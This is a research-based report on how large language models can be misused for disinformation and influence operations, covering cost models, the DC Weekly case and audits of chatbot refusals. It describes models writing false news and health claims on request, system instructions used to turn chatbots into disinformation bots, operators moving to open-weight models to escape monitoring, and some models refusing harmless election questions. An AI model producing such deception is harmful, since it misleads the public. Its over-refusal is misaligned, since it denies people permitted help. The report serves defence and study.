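# Large language models and deceptive text: the misuse concern after GPT-4 and the evidence on its scale

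## The concern about machine-written deception and where it came from

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write text in response to instructions. Since at least 2019, researchers and the companies that build them have warned that the models could make deception cheap. Anyone who wanted to fill a website with false news, or a comment section with comments from invented citizens, used to need people to do the writing. A language model can do much of that work. The worry is that false text will become more common, more persuasive and harder to trace, and that more people will believe falsehoods as a result.

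Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the people who spread it. Disinformation is false or misleading information that its makers or spreaders know to be false. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread disinformation that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory. Someone who believed the story and repeated it was spreading misinformation. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. Many academics use "misinformation" more narrowly, for falsehoods whose spreaders do not know they are false, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) notes. The broader sense is easier to work with because readers cannot tell from a false post what its writer believed.

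An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it, and its content may be true. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on social media, used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. It deceived the people it invited about who was inviting them.

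### How a model writes

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer tunes them by having the model predict the next word in real documents, over and over. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT series, trained GPT-2 this way on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. At this stage a model only continues the text it is given, so after "What is 15 times 37?" another exam question is as plausible a continuation as 555. Developers therefore usually train it further on human judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which makes it follow instructions. To write an answer, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

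The next-word stage of training does not check sentences against the world. The model improves by matching the wording of documents, and a false sentence can have typical wording. GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water. A model whose training text predates COVID-19 will answer questions about the disease with text that merely sounds right. Later training reduces the problem. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023, reports that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false claims about the world. But developers have to add accuracy through further training, and a person who wants a fluent falsehood can ask the model to write one.

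### GPT-2 and the argument over release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and, against the custom of the field, withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four foreseeable malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI also wrote that this technology, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, was "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns", but it gave no figure for the reduction. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage only about half the time.

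A day later, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction from academics who worked on language processing was largely negative. They said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no good reason to withhold it. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued for caution. It acknowledged that Photoshop had long made fakery possible, but argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

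The two camps were partly arguing about different things, because a model can be scientifically unremarkable and still be useful to spammers. The harder objection was that others could rebuild GPT-2, which OpenAI conceded in the announcement. It argued that withholding the model would at first limit who could do so and would allow time for discussion, and it called the decision an experiment that might turn out wrong.

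OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It had published a small version in February, which MIT Technology Review reported was 8% of the full size. A version with 345 million parameters came out in May and one with 774 million in August, when OpenAI said that malicious use of the August version could still change the plan. OpenAI released the full model in November, having "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

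That finding is weaker than it sounds, because a developer cannot see what people write with a model they have downloaded and run privately. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as outputs grew more reliable and coherent, so nine quiet months with GPT-2 were weak evidence about its successors. In at least one case, someone had already passed off GPT-2's text as human. When Idaho invited public comments on a change to its Medicaid programme in October 2019, a Harvard Medical School student submitted comments from GPT-2 as if ordinary citizens had written them. Goldstein and colleagues report that volunteers could not tell them from human comments. The student was running a study, so the episode shows that the deception was feasible but not whether anyone with worse motives wanted to try it.

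### GPT-3 and the human-machine team

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the model on its own servers and letting selected users send it requests. These users included a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The team's report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, 2021), tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

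GPT-3 did best at the most repetitive job, writing varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It could build a medium-length story from a headline, and did so consistently after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). It rewrote news articles to a new slant reasonably well, though the researchers warned that this test was small. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not say how potential followers would respond. Working with a human, it took only minutes to produce messages that targeted particular racial or religious groups with stereotypes and racist language. On the final job, persuasion, CSET found that the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected.

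The doubling is the most striking result and needs the most careful interpretation. Humans chose the messages, so it measures what people and a model can do working together. It is also based on survey answers, which may change over time.

The researchers predicted that GPT-3 would help people write moderate- to high-quality messages at a much greater scale than before, but would not replace all of them. They wrote, as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA". They thought governments such as those of China and Russia were well able to deploy a system of this kind, and they considered their own results a low-end estimate of what it could offer. They admitted that it was hard to know whether adversaries would choose to use one. They advised defenders to target fake accounts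 and the other infrastructure that spreads messages, because the text itself was too hard to distinguish from human writing.

### Actors, behaviour and content

The most systematic early statement of the concern is a January 2023 paper by Goldstein and colleagues, which grew out of an October 2021 workshop that OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET held with 30 experts. Goldstein and colleagues made one judgement with high confidence, that language models would be useful for influence operations. They called the exact form of that use unclear and the whole exercise "inherently speculative". They sorted the likely changes using a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates a campaign's actors, behaviour and content.

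They expected lower costs to attract more propagandists, and more kinds of them. They also expected firms that sell propaganda as a service to win more business. These firms make it harder to control access to language models, because a marketing company has legitimate reasons to use one and will probably get access.

As for behaviour, campaigns would become easier to scale, and expensive tactics such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others would become cheaper. New tactics might also appear, especially chatbots that argue one-on-one with a target in real time, or articles rewritten for each demographic group.

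On content, the authors predicted that messages would become more credible and harder to discover. Investigators have often caught fake personas through small slips, such as a misused idiom or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe, and have caught networks of accounts pasting the same words. The *Inside Syria Media Center*, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran with invented journalists, was exposed after those journalists plagiarised one another and an editor elsewhere noticed. A model that writes new, idiomatic text every time would remove the need for copying. Accounts would still give off other signals, and the authors expected detection systems to turn to those.

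They also saw a reason progress in the models might matter less than it seemed. If most operations work by flooding distracted people with short posts, they gain little from a model that can write long and subtle ones. One of the open questions they listed was when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public. OpenAI had largely settled that question before the paper came out by opening ChatGPT to everyone at the end of November 2022.

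### What OpenAI expected of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. In the system card, it said it expected the model to be better than GPT-3 at producing realistic, targeted content, and saw a risk that people would use it to mislead. It also expected GPT-4 to be better at persuasion, extrapolating from studies in which GPT-3's political appeals had been nearly as effective as human ones and from GPT-4's performance on related language tasks.

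OpenAI also had some direct evidence from more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in disinformation, whom it had recruited to probe GPT-4 for weaknesses. It concluded from their work that GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains, especially if teamed with a human editor". The model offered plausible suggestions for setting two factions against each other, and wrote realistic messages when testers gave it personal details about a target. Its invented facts made it less useful to propagandists when reliability mattered. The section on disinformation gives examples but no success rates, and OpenAI noted that its pool of testers was skewed towards English-speaking, Western countries. Many of the examples come from an early version with few safeguards, and the released version refused the same requests.

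OpenAI also warned that a large amount of false text could cast doubt on all information, even if no one believed any particular lie. That doubt would help people who want to dismiss true reports about themselves as fake, an advantage the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had called the "liar's dividend".

### From cheap text to harm

Goldstein and colleagues arranged the possible defences as a kill chain, in which an attack needs every step and a defender can interrupt it at any of them. A propagandist needs a capable model to exist, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience receptive to it. Defenders can intervene at the matching stages of model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. For example, developers could build models that stick more closely to facts or restrict who may use them, platforms could require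 proof that an account belongs to a person, and schools and other institutions could teach media literacy. Goldstein and colleagues found no single measure that was technically feasible, institutionally tractable, free of serious side effects and highly effective.

That scheme starts with a propagandist who has already decided to use a model. It is uncertain whether propagandists make that decision and whether harm results. The full concern depends on a chain of six links.

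| Link | What has to be true | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A model makes deceptive text more cheaply than paid writers do | Cost per usable message, including human checking |
| Refusal | The model complies, or the operator finds another that will | Rates of compliance; supply of models without safeguards |
| Persuasion | Readers of the text change their minds | Attitudes of readers against those of a control group |
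| Use | Operators adopt models for real campaigns | Cases that AI companies, platforms and investigators uncover |
| Reach | The text gets in front of real people | Views by genuine users |
| Harm | People or institutions end up worse off | Changes in belief or conduct, against what would have happened anyway |

Evidence that machine-written text can pass as human does not show that it persuades people or reaches an audience. In an experiment described by Goldstein and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered both kinds at the same rate on some topics and answered the machine-written emails only slightly less often on others. The text therefore passed as constituents' letters, but the response rates don't show whether it changed any votes. Text also has to be distributed,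 and a cheaper supply of posts is of little use to an account that nobody follows. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the threat actors it catches typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

The step from reach to harm is just as uncertain. Researchers tend to count clicks and shares, which are poor proxies for influence. When Christopher Bail and colleagues compared Twitter users who had interacted with IRA accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, they found no substantial effect on political attitudes. Falsity is also a poor proxy for harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 items in any medium that involved AI, or possibly did, and that the British charity Full Fact had checked. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. The other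 46 did have that potential, so the finding does not justify ignoring such material.

Even when the harm is clear, the model contributed only the harm that would not have happened without it. The Soviet story about HIV spread widely without a language model.

Some harms do not require every step in the chain. An operation meant to distract people from an awkward story does not have to persuade them of anything. The liar's dividend requires even less, since a politician can call a genuine document machine-written even if no one has ever run a campaign with a model.

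## What false text costs with and without a language model

The first step is producing the text. A language model can draft a post for a fraction of a cent, but someone usually reads the draft before it goes out, and some drafts are useless. Whether the model saves an operator money depends mostly on the cost of that review and the share of drafts that are usable, and hardly at all on what the AI company charges.

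### The break-even calculation

Call the cost of a post written by a person h. A draft from a model costs c to generate and r to check, and a share u of the drafts is good enough to publish. To get one usable post, the operator needs 1/u drafts on average and pays to generate and check all of them, so a usable post costs

(c + r) / u.

The model is cheaper than the writer when this figure is below h, that is, when u is greater than (c + r)/h.

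Suppose a writer costs $1.00 a post, checking a model's draft costs $0.20, and generating one costs practically nothing. The model then costs as much as the writer if 20% of its drafts are good. If 80% are good, a post costs $0.25 and the operator saves 75%. If only 10% are good, a post costs $2.00, twice the writer's price.

This simplifies Musser's calculation in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that had tested GPT-3. When c is near zero, the break-even share is r/h, the time it takes to check a post divided by the time it takes to write one. If an article takes hours to write and minutes to read, a model can fail often and still save time. A model has to succeed much more often on ten-word comments, because a person can write one almost as fast as judge one. But Musser points out that a model may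 be less reliable at longer pieces. The terms also affect each other, since a checker who repairs weak drafts instead of discarding them raises u but also raises r by spending longer on each one.

### What a draft costs in 2026

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Musser estimated that a social media post is about 40 tokens long. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, so a post of that length cost about a quarter of a cent.

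The table repeats the calculation with prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and, for Luna, the cheapest model, from OpenAI's rate card for business customers. It assumes 500 tokens of instructions and a 40-token post. Many current models also work through a problem in text before they answer, so the fourth column adds 1,000 output tokens for that text. The last column uses the higher figure, with h at $1.00 and r at $0.20 as before.

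| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | c, answer only | c, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 / $40.00 | 0.56 cents | 4.56 cents | 24.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 / $10.00 | 0.14 cents | 1.14 cents | 21.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.007 cents | 0.057 cents | 20.1% |

Changes in model prices matter little for this calculation. Even using the most expensive model moves the break-even share by less than five percentage points, and an operator writing short posts has little reason to use it. Since 2023, prices for the most expensive models have fallen only from $60 to $40 per million output tokens. Prices for the cheapest models have fallen much faster. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a cut of roughly 80% in July to the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, which brought it to $1.20 per million output tokens,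 and its successor costs less than half that. Prices sometimes rise, too. Google scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

Whole articles are also cheap to generate. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write false or misleading news articles and recorded the cost. An article cost 1.45 cents on average, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. These figures exclude attempts that the models refused or botched. Checking the facts in one of these articles cost about 18 cents with an automated agent that used a language model and web search.

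The 18 cents is what a defender pays to find out whether an article is true. A propagandist does not need to know that, so the figure should not be mistaken for r. The propagandist's checker looks instead at things such as whether the text keeps to the desired line, whether it sounds native, and whether the model has left in a remark about being a model. That is quicker work, and part of it can be automated. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tests how consistently small models keep to an assigned persona and concludes that fully automated production of influence content is already within reach. Consistency is only part of what a checker looks for, and the paper notes that it may also make the accounts easier to detect. But if operators did drop the human reader, r would fall towards zero and a post would cost almost nothing. Musser thought this plausible in 2023 for campaigns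 that aim only to distract, where the quality of a single post hardly matters.

### Musser's estimate

The $1.00 writer is hypothetical. To estimate the real cost, Musser relied on press reports about Russian operations, mostly the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, which appear to be linked. Job advertisements and leaked budgets implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and similar reports put output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

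The checking speed was harder to find. Musser assumed that a person could prompt a model and review its drafts 2 to 10 times as fast as they could write posts from scratch, a range taken from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of these values and worked out the break-even share for each. The average was 25%, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%. Nearly all of that spread came from uncertainty about checking speed. Setting c, the cost of generating drafts, to zero lowers the average only to about 20%.

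Savings grow quickly above the break-even point. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could cut content costs by up to about 70%. If three in four drafts were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million tweets (95% interval: $430,000 to $9.4 million). Campaigns of that size have existed. Musser estimated from files Twitter released on operations it had removed that accounts tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and those tied to Turkey 15 million. But some of that posting was already automated. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were quotations from the Quran, which a language model could hardly have made cheaper to produce.

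Three million dollars over 10 million posts is also a small sum for a government. The saving probably matters more to small operators and to firms that sell influence as a service, which Goldstein and colleagues had expected to gain business. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer such services.

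The wage and output figures, which come from a handful of reports on one country, are the weakest part of the analysis, as Musser acknowledges. They may also be too high for the crudest work, since human propagandists save time by pasting the same text repeatedly. Musser answers that quotas and monthly wages already include the time saved by pasting, so the average cost is still accurate. That is reasonable for the Russian operations, but for an operator who only wants copied text, pasting is far cheaper than using a writer or a model.

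### What monitoring can add to the bill

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close propagandists' accounts. Musser treated each closure as a penalty equal to half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, about $6.84 on average, after which the propagandist opens a new account. If the only alternative is to pay writers, and 75% of the model's drafts are usable, the company would have to catch misuse in about 4% of outputs (95% interval 0.9% to 12%) to make human writing cheaper again. A catch rate below 0.1% would have little effect.

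Open-weight models change this result because an operator can download and run them without the developer monitoring their use. In the worked example, if 75% of the drafts from the monitored model are usable and 70% of those from an open-weight model are, a post costs 26.7 cents with the first and 28.6 cents with the second. Monitoring can therefore add at most about 2 cents to the cost of a post before the operator switches to the open-weight model. Without that alternative, it could add 73 cents before the operator went back to human writers.

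Musser calculated that monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of producing 10 million tweets if the open-weight model worked 90% as well as the monitored one and both produced usable text more than half the time. Musser gives a higher figure, $740,000, for models closer in performance, with usable output 75% and 70% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which yields about $100,000 at the average values. By any of these figures, the most that monitoring could add is far below the $3 million that the model saves.

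The comparison leaves out the fixed cost of setting up an open-weight model. Musser estimated that further training would cost $600, which an operator would recover after about 130,000 posts if the monitored model were equally good and its monitoring caught one output in a thousand. An operator who trained a model from scratch, at $4.6 million, would need about 410 million posts to recover the cost. Musser concluded that even governments had little economic reason to build their own models.

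All of this assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest option, but Musser doubted that they always do. Some departments may value a large staff, and some operators may choose whatever is easiest to use. Monitoring could deter such operators even where switching would save them money.

### The rest of the budget

Cheaper text greatly reduces the cost of a campaign only if writing was a large part of the budget. If writing takes 20% of the budget, a 75% saving on writing cuts the total by 15%. Even free writing would cut it by only 20%, because the operator still has to pay for accounts, staff and advertising.

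Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of an influence operation's spending. The closest thing is a 2014 BuzzFeed News report, cited by Musser, which put the Internet Research Agency's annual budget at $10 million, with half of it set aside for cash payments, probably wages. If all of those wages had paid for writing, a 75% saving on writing would have cut the total by 37.5%. Writing's true share of the budget was surely lower. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a team of 400 at the agency that published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height around the 2016 American election, across 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is two or three pieces per person per week, far fewer than quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour would produce. The two counts may cover different things, but the staff also likely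 spent much of their time on other work.

Accounts are a separate expense, though opening one is cheap. Platforms usually verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and a grey market sells access to numbers in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives global average prices of 8 cents per verification for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and about $1 for WhatsApp. As with drafts, some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. Eight cents would pay for over a thousand posts from Luna, so even the cheapest account costs far more than a post. A verified account also starts with no followers, and the platform may remove it. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts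 often costs more than writing its content.

Crude deception was already cheap in this market before language models were widely available. A 2022 study co-written by one of the Cambridge researchers found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post. That is roughly 5 cents per comment, which is below Musser's range for human writing and includes the use of an account, so a language model could save these buyers almost nothing.

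The best evidence on the cost of finding an audience comes from a study of ordinary political persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 in total, of which running the model accounted for about 5 cents, or little more than 1%.

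Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of changing one person's mind. In their survey experiments, about 5 people in 100 still held the new view a month or so later, so at $3.68 per conversation, each persuaded voter cost about $74. Cheaper ways of recruiting people lowered this to as little as $48, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. The chatbot's advantage depends on generous assumptions, as they partly acknowledge. They credited the chatbot with its full effect from the survey but assumed that real-world advertisements achieve only 1% of theirs, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. With the median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The cheapest source of conversations, the survey platform Prolific, also had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes.

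### DC Weekly before and after

All these figures come from models and experiments. The best field evidence on what happens when a real propaganda outlet adopts a language model is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025). It examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack and colleagues had already downloaded a nearly complete record of its posts, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023.

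Until 20 September 2023, every DC Weekly story was a word-for-word copy of an article on another site, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, or the Russian state broadcaster RT, sometimes with the original outlet's name changed to DC Weekly's. From that day on, searches for the wording found no matches, although many stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a piece published elsewhere on the same date. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included the model's remarks on its instructions, for instance that the tone was meant to be critical of American support for Ukraine. Evidently nobody read the articles very carefully before they went up. The operators had cut r in the formula to almost nothing, and as a result they published text that revealed their use of a language model.

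After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline. Otherwise, they would have counted the recovery as an effect of AI.

The 2.4 is not the saving from Musser's model, because DC Weekly used the language model to replace copying, which costs less than either human or machine writing. The language model seems to have let the operators use more sources. They could take a neutral story from Fox News or a Russian-language one from state media and have it translated, rewritten and slanted. Before, they had depended on sites that already shared their slant. They also had the language model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use. This fits the increase in output, but it improved range and originality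 more than it cut the cost of writing.

The topics also changed. A standard classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on how clearly it dealt with a subject. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for domestic American news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel in October, but the increases for guns and crime remained when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended this shift or it was a side effect.

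Their evidence that coverage became more diverse is less convincing. They sorted the text into 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article, which is zero when an article has only one topic and grows as it spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which the paper calls "almost twice" as high. More importantly, this average measures how much individual articles mix topics, not how many topics the site covers. A site with one article on each of 28 subjects would have very diverse coverage but an average entropy of zero. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth.

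To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly picked 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after, and asked people how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Both sets of articles raised agreement. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site about equally credible (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1). With ten articles in each set, the experiment might not have detected a modest loss of persuasiveness. The older articles were written by people at RT and similar outlets, so the results suggest that the model could rewrite propaganda without obviously making it worse.

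A study of one site, with no comparison site, cannot establish that the model caused the rise in output. Wack and colleagues say that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time, and new staff or a bigger budget could have led both to more articles and to the use of AI. The 2.4 figure also does not cover the invented stories that made DC Weekly notorious. The site helped to spread more than a dozen of these, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, including one that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. The researchers describe those stories as carefully crafted. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The study also has no figures for what the operators spent before or after they began using the model, so it cannot show whether articles became cheaper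 to produce.

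## When models refuse, and what refusal changes

The cost calculation assumes that the model writes whatever the operator asks for. To prevent that, a company that runs a model on its own servers can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter requests and answers, or look for abuse across an account's activity and close the account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the terms model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring for roughly these measures.

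Refusals, filters and monitoring differ in how much they can take into account. A model learns to refuse because the people rating its answers prefer a polite refusal to a harmful reply, but its refusals are based only on the current conversation. A filter is a separate program that blocks whatever it classifies as forbidden, and the company can update it without retraining the model. Monitoring is slower but uses more information. Investigators can see that one user has asked for 40 comments from 40 imaginary people, and they can search the internet for those comments.

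That wider view matters because disinformation is hard to recognise from a single request. Unlike instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous no matter who asks for them, an angry comment about rising rents is dangerous only if the person complaining does not exist or dozens of fake accounts post versions of it, and neither is visible in the request. Requests to translate an article or tidy up a memo look even more ordinary. A model that refused all such work would be useless to honest campaigners and most office workers.

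### What chatbots have agreed to write

The best-known early test came out about a week after GPT-4. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a database of prominent false stories. In January 2023 its analysts asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to present 100 of these stories as true, in forms such as news articles and television scripts. In March they gave GPT-4 the same prompts. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023) reported in *Misinformation Monitor* that GPT-3.5 produced 80 of the false stories and GPT-4 produced all 100, including the old Soviet story about HIV, which GPT-3.5 had refused to write. GPT-4 included disclaimers in 23 responses, compared with 51 for GPT-3.5.

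OpenAI had just announced that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI's and NewsGuard's results can both be right, since OpenAI used its own set of forbidden requests and NewsGuard's may have fallen largely outside it. NewsGuard concluded that GPT-4 had fewer guardrails, but part of the change may be that GPT-4 was better at following instructions. At least one prompt told the chatbot to leave out contrary evidence, so adding a disclaimer meant disobeying the prompt. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation even if the chatbot went on to debunk the story, which makes GPT-3.5 look somewhat worse than it was. When NewsGuard ran a similar test in August 2023, GPT-4 produced 98 of 100 false stories and Google's Bard produced 80.

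Writing a falsehood on request is a different failure from repeating one by mistake. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a case of the second kind, in which chatbots treated Russian propaganda sites such as the "Boston Times" as real newspapers. Better accuracy helps prevent such mistakes but does little to stop a model from writing falsehoods on request. GPT-4 was more accurate than its predecessor and still wrote all 100 false stories it was asked for.

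NewsGuard's prompts were blatant. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), Angus Williams and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London tried requests closer to what an operation would need. They built DisElect, a set of 2,200 prompts, half about false claims on how to vote in British towns and half about stories on 50 members of Parliament. The prompts covered each stage of a campaign: a news story, the accounts to spread it, their posts and the replies. The researchers gave them to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the answers.

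The models refused 6.8% of the prompts about voting and 12.4% of those about politicians. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any part of the test. About another fifth of the answers were "soft refusals", which did not openly decline but failed to deliver what the prompt asked for. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of the soft refusals and incoherent answers, so most of them probably reflect a lack of ability and should not be counted as protection. The true rate of outright refusal may be a little lower than reported, because in a sample of 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand, 16% of those GPT-3.5 Turbo had labelled as refusals were something else.

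DisElect also included 50 harmless questions about elections, to test whether models that refuse malicious prompts refuse harmless ones too. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of both, and the paper's summary presents this as the general pattern. But Gemini 1.0 Pro refused many of the malicious prompts and none of the harmless ones, so a developer can apparently make a model refuse malicious prompts without making it refuse harmless ones. All three models refused more often when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the same story was about a woman rather than a man, or about a Labour politician rather than a Conservative.

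Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the content looks innocuous and is not necessarily misleading, so the low refusal rates do not simply show that safeguards failed. One of their four stories about politicians was that the politician had approved a nuclear power station, and many prompts only asked for a short biography of a resident of some town. A model has no good reason to refuse to write such a biography, even though a propagandist could use it.

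### Health falsehoods

Models vary widely in whether they refuse to write health disinformation, even though the falsehood is usually visible in the request, which should make refusing easier. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an audit published in the BMJ in 2024, in which Anthropic's Claude 2 consistently declined to write health disinformation, while GPT-4 in ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro, and Meta's Llama 2 all wrote it. GPT-4 refused the same requests when the researchers reached it through Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, but 12 weeks later it no longer did, so a single test is weak evidence of how a product will behave a few months later. The difference between ChatGPT and Copilot suggests that Copilot's refusals came from something Microsoft had added and then changed.

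Models can also be misused through the standing instructions that a company sets when it builds a product on one, which the product's users normally never see. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, used such instructions to try to turn five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, into health disinformation chatbots. KarmActive's *AI Chatbots Generate 88% False Health Information When Manipulated, New Study Warns* (2025) reports that 88% of the answers were false and that four of the five models gave only false answers. If each model answered the same number of questions, the fifth gave false answers about 40% of the time.

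A newer audit, published in 2026, had much better results for two companies. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues tested six consumer chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025, using 90 prompts on six topics. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, even when the prompts disguised their purpose. Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses against disguised requests.

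ChatGPT's clean record suggests that a developer can make refusal work fairly well when the claim is recognisably false. The chatbot may still fail sometimes, since even 90 clean answers in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The audit also isn't evidence of progress since the earlier test of standing instructions, because it examined finished consumer products and that test did not. It predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so it describes the products of a year ago.

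An operator whom ChatGPT refuses, however, can switch to another chatbot, so the most compliant one matters more than the average. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly all of the medical disinformation that researchers requested. The most resistant system in that study, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, rejected only 15 of 50 requests over four rounds of attempts.

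### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The six-part plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, accusations that Takaichi had far-right leanings, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs.

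At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now under way. The report followed the original plan closely, except that it no longer mentioned Inner Mongolia. It listed hashtags the operators had launched, including a Japanese one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found a few posts using that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, dating from late October onwards. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

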